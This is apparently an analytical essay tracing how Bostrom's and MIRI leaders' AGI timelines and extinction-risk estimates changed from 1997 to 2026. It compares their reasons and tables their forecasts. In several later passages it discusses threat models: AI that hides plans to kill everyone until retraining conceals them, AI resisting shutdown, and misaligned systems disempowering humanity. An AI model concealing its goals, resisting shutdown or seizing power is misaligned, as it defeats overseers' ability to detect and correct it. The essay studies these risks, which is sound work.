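In a 1997 paper, Bostrom made a case for expecting superintelligence within the first third of the 21st century. He estimated the brain's processing power at between 10^14 and 10^17 operations per second. For the higher figure, he multiplied the number of neurons in the brain by the connections per neuron, the signals per second and the bits per signal. The lower figure came from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had compared the retina with computer programs that detect edges in images. The fastest supercomputer in 1997 managed 1.5 × 10^12 operations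 per second. If speeds kept doubling every 12 to 18 months, supercomputers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. Bostrom also made "a wild guess" that neuroscientists would know enough about the brain's basic principles in another fifteen years.

The lower hardware forecast came true on time. In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom reported that an IBM machine had passed Moravec's figure, but that general AI seemed to have had no dramatic breakthrough. In March 2008 he added that he had only meant to outline the case for superintelligence by 2033, and that he thought the chance of it arriving by then was less than 50%. His median was therefore later than 2033, but he did not say how much later.

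*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey they ran in 2012 and 2013 about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as AI that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They invited about 550 people: participants at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI and at two AGI conferences in Oxford, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited living authors in AI. Of these, 170 replied.

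The median respondent gave a 10% chance of such AI by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075, assuming nothing major disrupted science. The mean year for a 50% chance was 2081, because a few people chose very distant years. Another 28 people said the chance would never reach 90%, and Müller and Bostrom left them out of the averages. Counting their answers as later than any date would move the median year for a 90% chance beyond 2075.

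Enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. In a review of AI forecasts, the grantmaker Coefficient Giving notes that the researchers pressed 17 of the most-cited authors who had not answered, and that the two who then replied gave earlier dates than their group's mean and median. With only two replies, this is weak evidence against the suspicion.

In the first chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that the survey medians did not put enough probability on later dates for human-level AI. He thought that a 10% chance of no such AI by 2075, or even by 2100, "seems too low". A participant in *Superintelligence reading group 2*, an online discussion of the book, asked whether Bostrom should trust his own opinion over that of so many experts. Bostrom's objection was about the later dates, so we can't infer his own median from it. He could have agreed with the experts' median of 2040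 and still thought there was a 25% chance that human-level AI would arrive after 2075. In the same chapter, he gave it a "fairly sizeable chance" of arriving by mid-century and said that it might come much sooner or much later.

The survey also allows a rough test of the timeline-driven account, because Müller and Bostrom asked people to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist at some point and to give the probability of each kind of outcome. The AGI conference participants had the earliest median date, 2040, and, as the account predicts, gave the highest average probability of existential catastrophe, 24%. But the philosophy conference participants had a median date of 2048, only two years earlier than that of the Greek researchers and the most-cited authors, and gave catastrophe an 18% chance, compared with 6% and 8% in those two groups. A two-year difference can hardly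 explain a risk estimate more than twice as high. The groups also differed in many other ways, and these are averages, so the comparison can't show what influenced any one person's estimate.

### The dates move closer

In the spring of 2017 MIRI announced that its senior staff had reassessed their timelines and now thought early AGI more likely. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) attributed the change partly to the growing money and talent in AI research and to leading groups such as DeepMind and OpenAI openly trying to build AGI. It also cited AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which within months had gone from being unable to beat the weakest human professionals to dominating the best. MIRI thought this progress had come mostly from scaling up existing techniques, which suggested that AI needed fewer new ideas than MIRI had supposed.

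MIRI staff gave AGI before 2035 a "moderately higher" probability than they had a year or two earlier, but collectively they still gave a medium-to-high probability to scenarios without AGI by then. They had no consensus, and MIRI did not publish the individual figures, so it is impossible to say how far Yudkowsky or Soares had moved.

For several years, Yudkowsky avoided giving a median date for human-level AI. In December 2021 he conceded that his outward behaviour seemed to reveal a median "well before 2050". A year later, soon after ChatGPT's release, he guessed that scaling it up would not be enough for AGI and that the remaining progress would take "surprisingly long". Even so, he said only that parents conceiving then might have a fair chance of seeing their child reach kindergarten. In March 2023 he wrote of parents grieving over a daughter's first lost tooth because they thought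 she would not get to grow up.

A LessWrong commenter combined these remarks with Yudkowsky's bets on a prediction market and inferred a median of 2029, with a very wide range. The inference is shaky because a "fair chance" of reaching kindergarten could mean 30% or 70%. The bets were also on AI wiping out humanity by 2030, so they depend on how dangerous he thinks AI is as well as when he expects it to reach human level.

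The 2023 staff poll is firmer evidence about MIRI as a whole. MIRI used the definition of AGI from a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, and most of the researchers who answered expected it in less than ten years. The median answer corresponds to 2032, the mean to about 2038, and the outlier to 2075.

Bostrom's dates have probably moved closer too, but he has given less evidence of it. In 2025 he said that a timeline of a year or two could not be ruled out. That is the early end of his distribution, and in 2014 he had already allowed for a chance of AI well before mid-century. When Bostrom writes in his 2026 paper that giving extra weight to the worst-off "further shortens timelines", he is referring to how long people should wait, not when developers will be ready.

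Soares's October 2026 risk estimate for the next decade implies that he thinks AI powerful enough to cause human extinction will more likely than not exist by 2036.

| Date of statement | Forecaster | Event | Forecast | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Yudkowsky | Singularity | 2021 | Reported by AI Impacts |
| October 2001 | Yudkowsky | Singularity | 90% between 2005 and 2020, peaking at 2008 to 2010 | First-hand |
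| January 2002 | Yudkowsky | Singularity | 2005 to 2020, more likely 2008 to 2015 | First-hand |
| March 2008 | Bostrom | Superintelligence | Less than 50% by 2033 | First-hand |
| 2009 | Yudkowsky | Self-improving AI | One to ten decades away | His words, as edited by Muehlhauser |
| 2013 | Muehlhauser | Human-level AI | Nobody should be 70% sure of under 30 years, or of over 100 | First-hand |
| 2013 | Muehlhauser | AGI | 2065 | A reader's figure, which he did not dispute |
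| 2013 | Yudkowsky | AGI | Median around 2035 | Muehlhauser's recollection |
| 2014 | Bostrom | Human-level AI | Sizeable chance by mid-century; more than 10% chance of none by 2075 | First-hand |
| 2017 | MIRI research staff | AGI | Medium-to-high probability of none by 2035 | Combined staff estimate |
| December 2021 | Yudkowsky | AGI | Median well before 2050 | First-hand, but read off his own behaviour |
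| 2022 to 2023 | Yudkowsky | AGI | Median of 2029 | Inferred by a commenter |
| Autumn 2023 | Most MIRI researchers | AGI | Median 2032, mean about 2038 | Staff poll |
| 2025 | Bostrom | Advanced AI | A year or two not ruled out | First-hand |
| October 2026 | Soares | AI able to cause extinction | More likely than not by 2036 | Inferred from his risk estimate |

### How far the dates moved

"Long-timeline pessimist" describes Muehlhauser and Bostrom better than it describes Yudkowsky. Muehlhauser apparently expected human-level AI in about half a century, and Bostrom thought the experts were too confident that it would arrive by 2075. Yudkowsky's predicted dates moved closer around 2000, then much further away, and then closer again.

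The last of these moves may have been small. If Muehlhauser remembered correctly, Yudkowsky's median in 2013 was about 2035. If he agreed with the median MIRI researcher in 2023, his median was then 2032. His expected wait would have fallen from 22 years to nine, but ten years of that drop is the time that passed between the two estimates. The predicted date would have moved only three years earlier, or six if the commenter's 2029 is right. At the rough rate of one percentage point of risk per lost year, from *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, this would add three to six points to his risk estimate.

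That result depends heavily on one colleague's memory. If Yudkowsky's median in 2013 was actually 2050, moving it to 2032 removed 18 years of preparation, and the same rate gives an 18-point increase in risk.

In 2001, when Yudkowsky was still hopeful, he expected human-level AI in seven to nine years. The median MIRI researcher expected about the same wait in 2023, so the length of the wait cannot explain most of the change in Yudkowsky's outlook.

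Muehlhauser would be a better subject for the test, since changing his estimate from 2065 to the early 2030s would have shortened his timeline by more than thirty years. But MIRI's polls and statements from after he left do not show whether he made that change.

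## Recording how much risk MIRI's leaders saw, from 2000 onwards

MIRI's leaders have given fewer probabilities of catastrophe than dates for AGI, and Yudkowsky dislikes both. In a thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he complains that after he spent two decades telling people to stop trading made-up timelines at parties, they started trading p(doom) instead. He would rather ask people what minimum policy they think would prevent extinction.

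Much of the record therefore consists of memories, outsiders' guesses and verbal descriptions. The forum user Jotto999 argued in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* that forecasts deserve credit only if the forecaster registers them in advance, gives probabilities, words them clearly and makes enough of them to rule out luck. Hardly anything below meets that standard. But the question here is only whether MIRI's leaders changed their minds, and a dated number would help answer it even if nobody could score the forecast.

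### From rescue to threat, 2000 to 2003

Yudkowsky's early fear of extinction was about nanotechnology. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, by the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel, quotes an essay that Yudkowsky last revised in 1999, when he was about twenty. Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010. He thought that people were virtually certain to misuse it deliberately, and that it could destroy the planet. He saw superintelligence as the way to avoid this, so he badly wanted it to come first. As Garfinkel understands it, this reasoning was a substantial part of the case for founding the institute that became MIRI.

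At that time, a shorter AI timeline would have made Yudkowsky less afraid of extinction, because it made superintelligence more likely to arrive first. He also argued that civilisation would eventually end in either superintelligence or extinction, and he expected one or the other soon.

He came to see AI itself as the threat when he stopped believing that greater intelligence brings greater morality. While he held that belief, he saw little risk whenever AI might arrive. Giving it up raised the risk he saw for every arrival date, so his timeline did not have to change. His worry grew while his timeline was steady or lengthening, the opposite of what we would expect if shorter timelines had caused it.

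It is harder to say how worried Yudkowsky was by 2003, because the evidence is his plans and explanations, not a probability. He still planned to build AGI. Garfinkel quotes a recruitment page, which he dates to 2005 at the latest, where Yudkowsky was looking for a few brilliant programmers and expected a better theory of AI to save them time. The plan fits better with a belief that his team had a real chance of building AGI safely, though someone who thought disaster almost certain might also try it as a last resort.

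### What "medium probability of success" meant

Yudkowsky and others had argued that MIRI had a "medium probability of success". In the 2013 LessWrong thread *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, where Shulman and Wei Dai debated fast AI workers, a user began by asking where this estimate came from and what counted as success. Yudkowsky answered that success most obviously meant building a Friendly AI, but that he would not count his life wasted if others reused MIRI's work after the institute had closed, or if later history showed that the work had mattered.

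MIRI's success is not the same as humanity's survival. Humanity might survive because another group solved alignment, because governments stopped the technology, or because alignment turned out to be easy. The chance that MIRI makes the difference is

> P(MIRI makes the difference) = P(humanity survives) × P(MIRI made the difference, given survival)

A user called Furcas thought humanity was probably doomed but, if it survived, gave MIRI perhaps a 50% chance of having been valuable. If Furcas had put the chance of survival at 4% (an invented figure), MIRI's chance of saving the world would be 2%. Someone who gave humanity an 80% chance of survival and MIRI a 2.5% chance of being the reason would also get 2%, despite seeing far less danger. Shulman, one of the less pessimistic people at MIRI, thought the institute's existence had lowered existential risk by less than ten percentage points,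 and said he was glad it existed.

An estimate of MIRI's success therefore sets only an upper limit on the risk. If MIRI has a 10% chance of saving the world, the chance of catastrophe can't be above 90%, but it could be anything below that. "Medium" may also mean less than 10%. In a 2016 question-and-answer session, Soares said he thought the phrase came from old arguments about whether to act on tiny probabilities, such as the chance of winning a lottery, and that either 1% or 10% would count as medium by comparison. He said only that MIRI's own odds were better than 1%, which is compatible with a risk of nearly 99%.

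In a more informative reply to Furcas, Yudkowsky wrote that if he believed what Furcas seemed to believe, he would be donating to MIRI while frantically looking for a way to save "my doomed world". This suggests that in 2013 he did not think of the world as doomed in the way Furcas did. But he declined to give a probability, saying that impossible things sometimes get done and that he did not know how to estimate the chance of that in advance.

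### Higher numbers from 2014 to 2021

Most later figures were above 50%. In 2014, the year Soares joined MIRI, the Financial Times reported his view that there was only a 5% chance of programming sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. That implies a 95% risk of catastrophe if people were certain to build advanced AI and it would be catastrophic without those safeguards. The newspaper was paraphrasing him, so its wording may not match his.

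In a 2015 reply to a popular article about superintelligence on the blog Wait But Why, Muehlhauser wrote that many of the worried people in the article were roughly 65% to 85% confident that superintelligence would lead to human extinction. As MIRI's director, he was well placed to know what such people thought, but his range is for a group, so it can't be assigned to Yudkowsky or anyone else in it.

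In March 2016, a year before MIRI announced that its timelines had shortened, Yudkowsky said he would be "pretty shocked" if life as we know it were still going on two years after an AI could pass a very demanding version of the Turing test, a test of whether a machine can pass for human in conversation. He added that he would be surprised if AI even got that far before the end of the world. This sounds as if he thought catastrophe was almost certain once such an AI existed. But a friendly superintelligence would also end life as we know it, so the first statement is partly about how fast he expected the world to change, while the second is more clearly pessimistic.

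Soares was vaguer that year, guessing that humanity had a "fairly low" probability of success, with wide error bars. According to Rob Bensinger, a colleague at MIRI, Soares's estimate had risen to at least 10% after a 2015 conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico, where he was impressed by the spirit of cooperation and by how well some important people understood the problem. It fell again when politics got worse and, separately, when he decided that those people understood less than he had thought. Bensinger mentions no change in timelines.

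Around 2020 Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher outside MIRI whose own estimate was below 10%, said he wouldn't be surprised if the median estimate among MIRI's researchers was about 50%. A survey that Bensinger ran in 2021 suggests the median was higher. Five MIRI researchers answered its second question, giving risks of 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%, with a median of 70% and a mean of 80%. The sample was small, and Bensinger warned that the rest of the staff could be much more or much less pessimistic.

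The answers also show how much people at the same institute disagreed. Three of them put the risk at about two-thirds, and the other two put it at 96% and 98%. In odds, the estimates ranged from about 2:1 to 49:1.

### "Death with Dignity"

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky published an essay whose title announced that MIRI had adopted a "Death with Dignity" strategy. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment or even try very hard, and that since survival was unattainable, people should aim to die with slightly more dignity. He measured dignity by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival, so doubling a tiny chance of survival, which he described as going "from 0% to 0%", would earn one point.

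The essay's date confused readers. It ends with an imagined questioner asking whether it was all an April Fools' joke. Yudkowsky answers "of course", then tells the questioner to decide by working out what is true. Bensinger later explained, in a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares both endorsed, that only the title and this last answer were jokes. The rest was Yudkowsky's honest view, though he did not mean "0%" literally. Yudkowsky had also called the situation "incredibly grim" in a discussion published in November 2021, so he was close to despair a year before ChatGPT came out, and well before some of his colleagues concluded from GPT-4 that AGI might need few new ideas.

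It's difficult to turn this into a number. If Yudkowsky was rounding to whole percentages, a chance of survival that still rounds to zero after doubling must be below 0.25%, which puts the risk above 99.75%. Bensinger's warning about loose wording is a reason not to rely on that calculation. Outsiders have interpreted the essay and Yudkowsky's other remarks differently. Garfinkel took him to mean a virtually 100% chance that AI would kill everyone, and Shah, in the discussion under Garfinkel's post, guessed "something like 99.99%". The blogger Scott Alexander, in a list read out on the SSC Podcast (2023), wrote only that Yudkowsky seems to think the risk is above 90%.

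These readings are close together in percentage points, but in odds they range from 9:1 to 9,999:1. Moving from 99% to 99.99% takes about as much evidence as moving from 50% to 99%. We can say that Yudkowsky became nearly certain of catastrophe, but not by what factor his odds rose.

His view was not MIRI's official position. Bensinger said that the people with most weight in MIRI's research decisions thought humanity's chance of success was very low, but that not everyone on the research team put it below 5%. MIRI did not require its staff to agree. Bensinger still encouraged more people to work on alignment, even if they initially doubted they would succeed.

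### Statements since 2024

In its April 2024 newsletter, MIRI (2024) described itself as "increasingly pessimistic" that humanity would solve alignment in time. The statement doesn't show how much more pessimistic MIRI had become, and solving alignment "in time" depends on both how hard the problem is and when AGI arrives.

Since then, Yudkowsky and Soares have mostly talked about what happens *if* somebody builds superintelligence. According to Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, their 2025 book argues that a superintelligence built with present methods would almost certainly end human life. Soares told Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, that almost all the ways it could go are bad for humans. In September 2026, Soares wrote in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* that everyone's death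 is "the most likely outcome" if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with anything like current techniques.

Soares does not seem to have become more hopeful, even though "most likely" is literally much weaker than "almost certainly" and could describe a 60% risk. Gioino reports that a month later, Soares compared his confidence to that of someone playing chess against grandmaster Magnus Carlsen, who can be sure of losing without knowing which piece will give checkmate. Soares probably chose the milder phrase in September for a general audience, which is one more reason not to read small changes of wording as changes of belief.

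His one recent number is "more than 50% that we don't have a decade", from an interview published on 21 October 2026, according to IBTimes UK. Because that estimate covers only ten years, his estimate of the total risk must be at least as high. The similarity between this figure and Yudkowsky's remembered 50% therefore doesn't show that nothing has changed.

In 2022, Yudkowsky wrote that he was taking some time off and trying a little less hard. In September 2026, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien celebrated "still being alive and fighting" in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* and called for all hands on deck. The mood had changed, but they still argued that superintelligence would kill everyone.

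| Date of the view | Whose view | Estimate | What it measures | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 to 2003 | Yudkowsky | AI changes from a rescue to a threat | Danger if AI is built | Verbal description |
| Early 2010s, by Garfinkel's dating | Yudkowsky | Around 50% | Total risk | Recollection from 2022 |
| 2013 | Yudkowsky | World apparently not "doomed" | Total risk | Verbal description |
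| 2014 | Soares | 95% | Chance of insufficient safeguards in advanced AI | Number paraphrased by a newspaper |
| 2015 | Many worried people, unnamed | 65% to 85% | Extinction from superintelligence | Muehlhauser's description of others |
| After the 2015 conference | Soares | 90% or less | Total risk | Bensinger's later report |
| March 2016 | Yudkowsky | "Pretty shocked" if ordinary life continued | Two years after human-level AI | Verbal description |
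| 2016 | Soares | Humanity's chance "fairly low" | Total risk | Verbal description |
| About 2020 | MIRI researchers | Median around 50% | Total risk | Shah's guess |
| 2021 | Five MIRI researchers | 66%, 70%, 70%, 96%, 98% | Risk from AI | Stated numbers |
| April 2022 | Yudkowsky | Close to 100% | Total risk | Verbal description; his "0%" was not literal |
| 2022 | Yudkowsky | 99.99% | Total risk | Shah's guess |
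| 2023 | Yudkowsky | Above 90% | Total risk | Alexander's guess |
| September 2026 | Soares | Everyone's death "most likely" | If built with current techniques | Verbal description |
| October 2026 | Soares | More than 50% | Extinction within ten years | Stated number |

### How far to trust the remembered 50%

Estimates of how much Yudkowsky's pessimism grew usually start from the "around the 50% range" he gave in "Death with Dignity". He was explaining why he no longer worked as hard, and said he had fought hardest when humanity's chance of survival seemed to be in that range. He did not say when this was. Garfinkel placed it in the early 2010s, which is plausible, but the passage would also fit the late 2000s.

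The number is also tied to a metaphor in which Yudkowsky pictured the chance of survival as an S-shaped curve that rises with effort and is steepest in the middle, where a little more effort makes the most difference. On such a curve, the slope at probability *p* is proportional to *p* × (1 − *p*), so the curve is still three-quarters as steep at 25% as at 50%, and more than a third as steep at 10%. He may be remembering that his work seemed worth exhausting himself for, which he could have felt almost as easily with a 25% chance of survival as with 50%.

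Hindsight can distort such a memory in either direction. People who have learned how something turned out tend to remember their earlier forecasts as closer to the result than they were. Nobody knows the outcome here yet, but a person who now feels sure of it may make the same mistake. Yudkowsky would then remember being more pessimistic than he was, and his real estimate might have been 30%. But people also tell their lives as stories, and a story about losing hope has to begin with some. If that shaped his memory, he would remember being less pessimistic than he was, and the real figure might have been 75%.

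The other evidence from the 2010s somewhat favours the second possibility. Soares's 5% chance of sufficient safeguards and Muehlhauser's 65% to 85% both date from within a few years of the period Garfinkel had in mind. Bensinger, who had seen the change from inside MIRI, guessed that Yudkowsky and Soares had moved gradually from "really quite gloomy" to "even gloomier", which does not fit a move from even odds to near certainty well. However, Yudkowsky's 2013 reply to Furcas points the other way, and none of the higher risk estimates is his own.

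His estimate rose by 49 percentage points if it went from 50% to 99%, or by 24 if it started at 75%. Soares may have ended up close to the view the Financial Times reported in 2014, after being more hopeful for a while. In the forum discussion *chapter 17 surprised me for how well it anticipated modern AI doomerism*, one participant thinks that people like Yudkowsky formed their high estimates 10 to 20 years ago and have not substantially changed them since. Another thinks that Yudkowsky warned of a significant risk for a long time but began arguing for a *high* probability only around the time deep learning emerged. There are too few published numbers to settle this, though Yudkowsky's own account supports at least some increase.

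### Whether his early confidence outran his arguments

Garfinkel thought even 50% had been too high an estimate in the early 2010s. His own estimate in 2022 was a low to middle single-digit percentage for this century. He thought Yudkowsky's arguments pointed to a real risk but had important gaps. Above all, they assumed a very sudden takeoff, which many researchers have since found less convincing.

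Garfinkel also criticised a 2016 introductory talk in which Yudkowsky relied on coherence arguments. These start from a theorem that an agent whose preferences are consistent in certain ways acts as if it is maximising a single measure of value. Shah and others had argued that the theorem implies little or nothing about how future AI systems will behave. Garfinkel later said that commenters on his post had shown him a more favourable reading of Yudkowsky's point and that he might drop the example.

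If Garfinkel is right about the gaps, the arguments alone do not explain why Yudkowsky's estimate was already so high. Short timelines do not explain it well either, since his median in 2013 was apparently more than twenty years away. Garfinkel suspects a tendency towards dramatic and overconfident predictions, and his best evidence is the nanotechnology forecast. Some commenters compared the forecast to a silly school essay. Garfinkel answered that few people of that age decide that a technology will probably kill everyone within a decade, found an organisation and spend years working on the problem. Such a tendency could explain why Yudkowsky's views were extreme, but not why he first expected AI to save the world and later to destroy it.

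Garfinkel's examples are also a biased sample, as he acknowledged. He chose the ones that came to mind after reading old papers and mailing lists, and he thought a fuller review would make Yudkowsky look better. He later conceded that he had not done enough to support the post's main claim, that people should defer to Yudkowsky no more than to other well-informed researchers.

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, objected that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, and that cautious people look better only because they have made no big claims. He agreed that Yudkowsky was probably overconfident, and suggested keeping the general direction of his views but reducing the confidence, perhaps by half. Shah replied that exact probabilities matter a great deal for some decisions. If the chance of doom from AI is 99.99%, preventing a pandemic that would wipe out humanity is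 worth one ten-thousandth of what it would be without that risk, because AI would almost certainly kill everyone anyway. Preventing the pandemic keeps more than half its value if the chance is below 50%.

Ngo also distinguished between the risk that a person's own reasoning implies and the risk they believe in after allowing for the fact that other intelligent people disagree. Someone whose own arguments point to a 95% risk might settle on 60% after making that allowance, without any change in the arguments. If Yudkowsky's 50% included such an allowance and his near certainty in 2022 did not, part of the apparent rise came from reporting a different kind of number.

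## Separating shorter timelines from MIRI's other reasons for pessimism

Between 2020 and 2023, Yudkowsky and Soares explained at length why they had so little hope. Some of their reasons concern when AGI will arrive, and others concern conditional risk, meaning how dangerous AGI will be whenever it arrives. A reason is mainly about timing if it would have lost most of its force had they learned that AGI was fifty years further away than they thought. If it would still have worried them almost as much, it is mainly about conditional risk.

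Any reason for pessimism that Yudkowsky already accepted in 2010 also can't explain why his risk estimate rose afterwards.

### A failed research programme

In 2017, the year it announced shorter timelines, MIRI started a large and mostly unpublished research programme. Soares and Yudkowsky hoped to find a new way to build AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent, the method of training a neural network through many small adjustments that reduce its errors. By the end of 2019, MIRI thought the work was progressing steadily but found the concrete results disappointing. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work.

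Soares was unsure whether MIRI's research had failed because of poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. The failure is evidence that alignment is hard for everyone if the subject was to blame, but much weaker evidence if MIRI carried out a good plan badly, because another group might do better. But MIRI's research leaders were already quite pessimistic about most other groups' proposals, and losing hope in their own did not make them more optimistic about the rest. Whatever its cause, the failure took away one of the few routes to a good outcome that they had believed in. In a forum discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, an employee called the institute's research push of 2020 and 2021 the right bet but said it had produced essentially nothing.

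Soares also wrote that they had lost hope partly because the work was going too slowly, given how far off AGI might be and how hard alignment seemed. He said the field was working "under a deadline". A project can miss a deadline because the deadline moves closer or because the work takes longer than planned. MIRI had moved its expected date for AGI closer in 2017, before it did most of this research, and it announced no further change in 2020. In between, it had learned mainly that the work was slow.

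The failure therefore raised the conditional risk, and probably raised it more for early AGI than for late AGI, because late AGI would leave time for another attempt.

### What Yudkowsky said about time in 2021

In a September 2021 online chat, which MIRI published that November, a guest asked Yudkowsky whether his grim outlook came mainly from technical or social difficulties. He said technical. He expected other developers to build AGI between three months and two years after the first one did, and he thought that aligning a system powerful enough to stop them would take longer. Even if the leading projects cooperated perfectly, he thought somebody else would then build an unaligned AGI and kill everyone.

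This argument is about the gap between the first developer and the next, which need not grow if AGI arrives in 2060 instead of 2030. Yudkowsky made a similar point when a guest proposed using AI only to speed up work that humans already knew how to check. He replied that somebody would end the world with code stolen from a less careful project about 50 years of ordinary research before the careful method was ready. Delaying both methods equally would leave the careful one just as far behind.

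He also argued more generally that, at the current rate of progress, whatever people learned about alignment over the next *N* years would not be enough for an AGI that arrived at the end of them. He did not specify *N*, so on this argument a later arrival would not help unless progress sped up. He doubted that more money would speed it up, because he thought most safety research was fake, pointless or predictable. But he said that something might go right if the field had ten more people like Paul Christiano, who at least tried to have fundamental ideas. A longer wait could therefore help if it gave the field time to find such people.

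Yudkowsky thought time had some value. He described the years left before AGI as a common resource that AI researchers use up whenever they publish an advance. He also said that even a miraculous idea about alignment would take a while to put into practice. When a guest defended the value of solving small problems over decades, he guessed that they disagreed because the guest had both longer timelines and a lower estimate of how hard alignment was. He objected to delay without a plan. When asked about stirring up public fear to slow AI down, he questioned what a two-year delay would be for "if we all die at the end".

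Much of the chat was about the difficulty of understanding AI systems. Yudkowsky expected developers to end up with a "completely inscrutable model" that would kill everyone if they made it more powerful. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro was more hopeful, and suggested allowing AI systems to run only if a computer had checked a mathematical proof that they would stay within safe limits. Yudkowsky asked if Omohundro was picturing AGI built 70 years later by completely different methods. He could not see how to prove anything relevant about a system made of enormous arrays of numbers. Mathematicians might prove a limit on its rounding errors, for example, but he did not think the danger came from rounding errors.

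He thought deep learning's opacity made alignment harder, but said that even a more readable kind of AI would leave humanity far from "out of the woods". People would still have to show that what they had proved was what they wanted, and the AI would still have to behave safely in situations too dangerous to test.

One of his remarks bears on both timelines and risk. He said he had been very unpleasantly surprised by how simple a system's design could be and still produce general abilities, and by how quickly such systems improved with more computing power. If AGI needs less new theory than he had thought, it will probably arrive sooner, and developers will probably understand it less well when it does.

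### One critical try

In June 2022, Yudkowsky published a list of more than forty reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. He wrote that he would accept a powerful AGI with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, but that humanity was not on course to achieve even that.

Yudkowsky's list separates two constraints. The first is a time limit, since more developers become able to build a lethal AGI as computers and algorithms improve. The second is that people must succeed on what he called the "first critical try", since the first serious mistake would be fatal. He wrote that humanity would be threatened even if it had unlimited safe attempts before a deadline, or unlimited time but only one attempt. He attributed most of the danger to having only one try. He thought that if people could go back four years after every failure, they would work out within a century which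 ideas were sound.

Some of the other reasons apply only to systems like today's. Training rewards a system for its outward behaviour, and nobody has a reliable way to train particular inner goals into it or to check that they are there. Other reasons would apply to almost any advanced AI. MIRI had tried and failed to describe mathematically an agent that would let people switch it off but wouldn't try to get itself switched off. That problem would remain even if programmers wrote all of the agent's code by hand.

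Yudkowsky was also pessimistic about AI developers and safety researchers. He argued that if one company discovered that its AI was planning to kill everyone and refused to run it, another could still run a similar system. If all the strongest developers held back together, they would only postpone the deadline, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide. He also thought that AI safety attracted people who preferred problems on which they could appear to succeed, and that nobody had a workable plan.

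The list also includes advice that could raise a risk estimate without any new evidence. Yudkowsky noted that young researchers often begin a difficult project optimistic and become cynical as they run into unexpected problems. He thought they should adopt the cynicism immediately, since the first big failure with AGI would be fatal. If he took this advice himself, some of his growing pessimism may have corrected for optimism he expected to lose anyway.

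| Reason | When stated | Effect on arrival date | Effect on conditional risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's main research programme failed | 2020 | None | Raises it, more for early AGI |
| Simple systems become general with enough computing power | 2021 | Brings it closer | Raises it if developers understand such systems less well |
| Researchers publish their advances | 2021 | Brings it closer | Raises it by helping rivals catch up |
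| Other developers follow within about two years | 2021, 2022 | None | Raises it at any date |
| Nobody can see or choose a trained network's goals | 2021, 2022 | None | Raises it for as long as developers use deep learning |
| Most safety research achieves little | 2021, 2022 | None | Raises it, and makes extra years less useful |
| The first serious mistake is fatal | 2022 | None | Raises it at any date |

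Most of these reasons affect conditional risk, but counting them does not show how much each one mattered. Some also predate the rise in pessimism after 2010. The need to succeed the first time can't explain much of that rise, because Bostrom had already warned in 2003 that a superintelligence might be impossible to stop. Better explanations are the failure of MIRI's research, the success of simple systems, and the poor opinion Yudkowsky had formed of a safety field that barely existed when he started. Only the success of simple systems clearly affected his timeline as well.

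### Soares's estimate beside Carlsmith's

Yudkowsky attached no probabilities to these reasons, but Soares attached some to his own when he reviewed Joe Carlsmith's report, which put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), Soares gave an 85% chance that building the relevant kind of AI would be possible and affordable by 2070. If so, he gave a 95% chance that aligned systems would be much harder to build than misaligned ones that people would still be tempted to use. Given both, he gave a 95% chance that misaligned systems would permanently disempower humanity. Multiplying the three gives 77%, which he thought was somewhat too low.

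Carlsmith had split his estimate into six steps. He gave a 65% chance that the relevant AI would be possible by 2070, and 80% that people would have strong incentives to build it. He then gave 40% that aligned systems would be much harder to build than misaligned ones, 65% that misaligned systems would seek power in damaging ways, 40% that this would grow into the disempowerment of all humanity, and 95% that such disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. The last five steps combine into a single risk, conditional on the first, that can be compared with Soares's.

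| | Soares | Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant AI possible by 2070 | 85% | 65% |
| Catastrophe by 2070, if it is | 90% | 8% |
| Catastrophe by 2070 | 77% | 5% |

If Carlsmith had adopted Soares's timeline and kept his other beliefs, his estimate would have risen from about 5% to just under 7%. If Soares had adopted Carlsmith's timeline, his would have fallen from 77% to 59%. In percentage points, the timeline therefore accounts for 2% or 25% of the gap between them, depending on which man changes his mind. Logarithms avoid this problem, because they turn a product of probabilities into a sum in which each step has a fixed share:

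> ln(0.85 ÷ 0.65) ÷ ln(0.77 ÷ 0.051) ≈ 0.27 ÷ 2.7 ≈ 10%

So about a tenth of the gap comes from the two men's different estimates of the chance that such AI will be possible by 2070, and the rest comes from what they expected to happen if it is.

Soares thought part of that disagreement came from Carlsmith's method. If someone splits an event into many steps and slightly underestimates the probability of each, the product can be far too low. He called this the multi-stage fallacy, and suspected that his own quick estimate had the same problem.

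Their other differences were about AI and the people who build it. Soares's pessimism required only that alignment be too hard to solve between the day one team had a sufficiently capable AGI and the day somebody used one recklessly. Carlsmith expected years of useful experiments on increasingly capable systems before then. Soares, citing the world's response to the coronavirus, expected the people in charge to blunder. He could imagine a company finding that its AI was planning to kill everyone, and simply retraining it until the plans no longer showed. Carlsmith thought such a blatant discovery would cause much more alarm.

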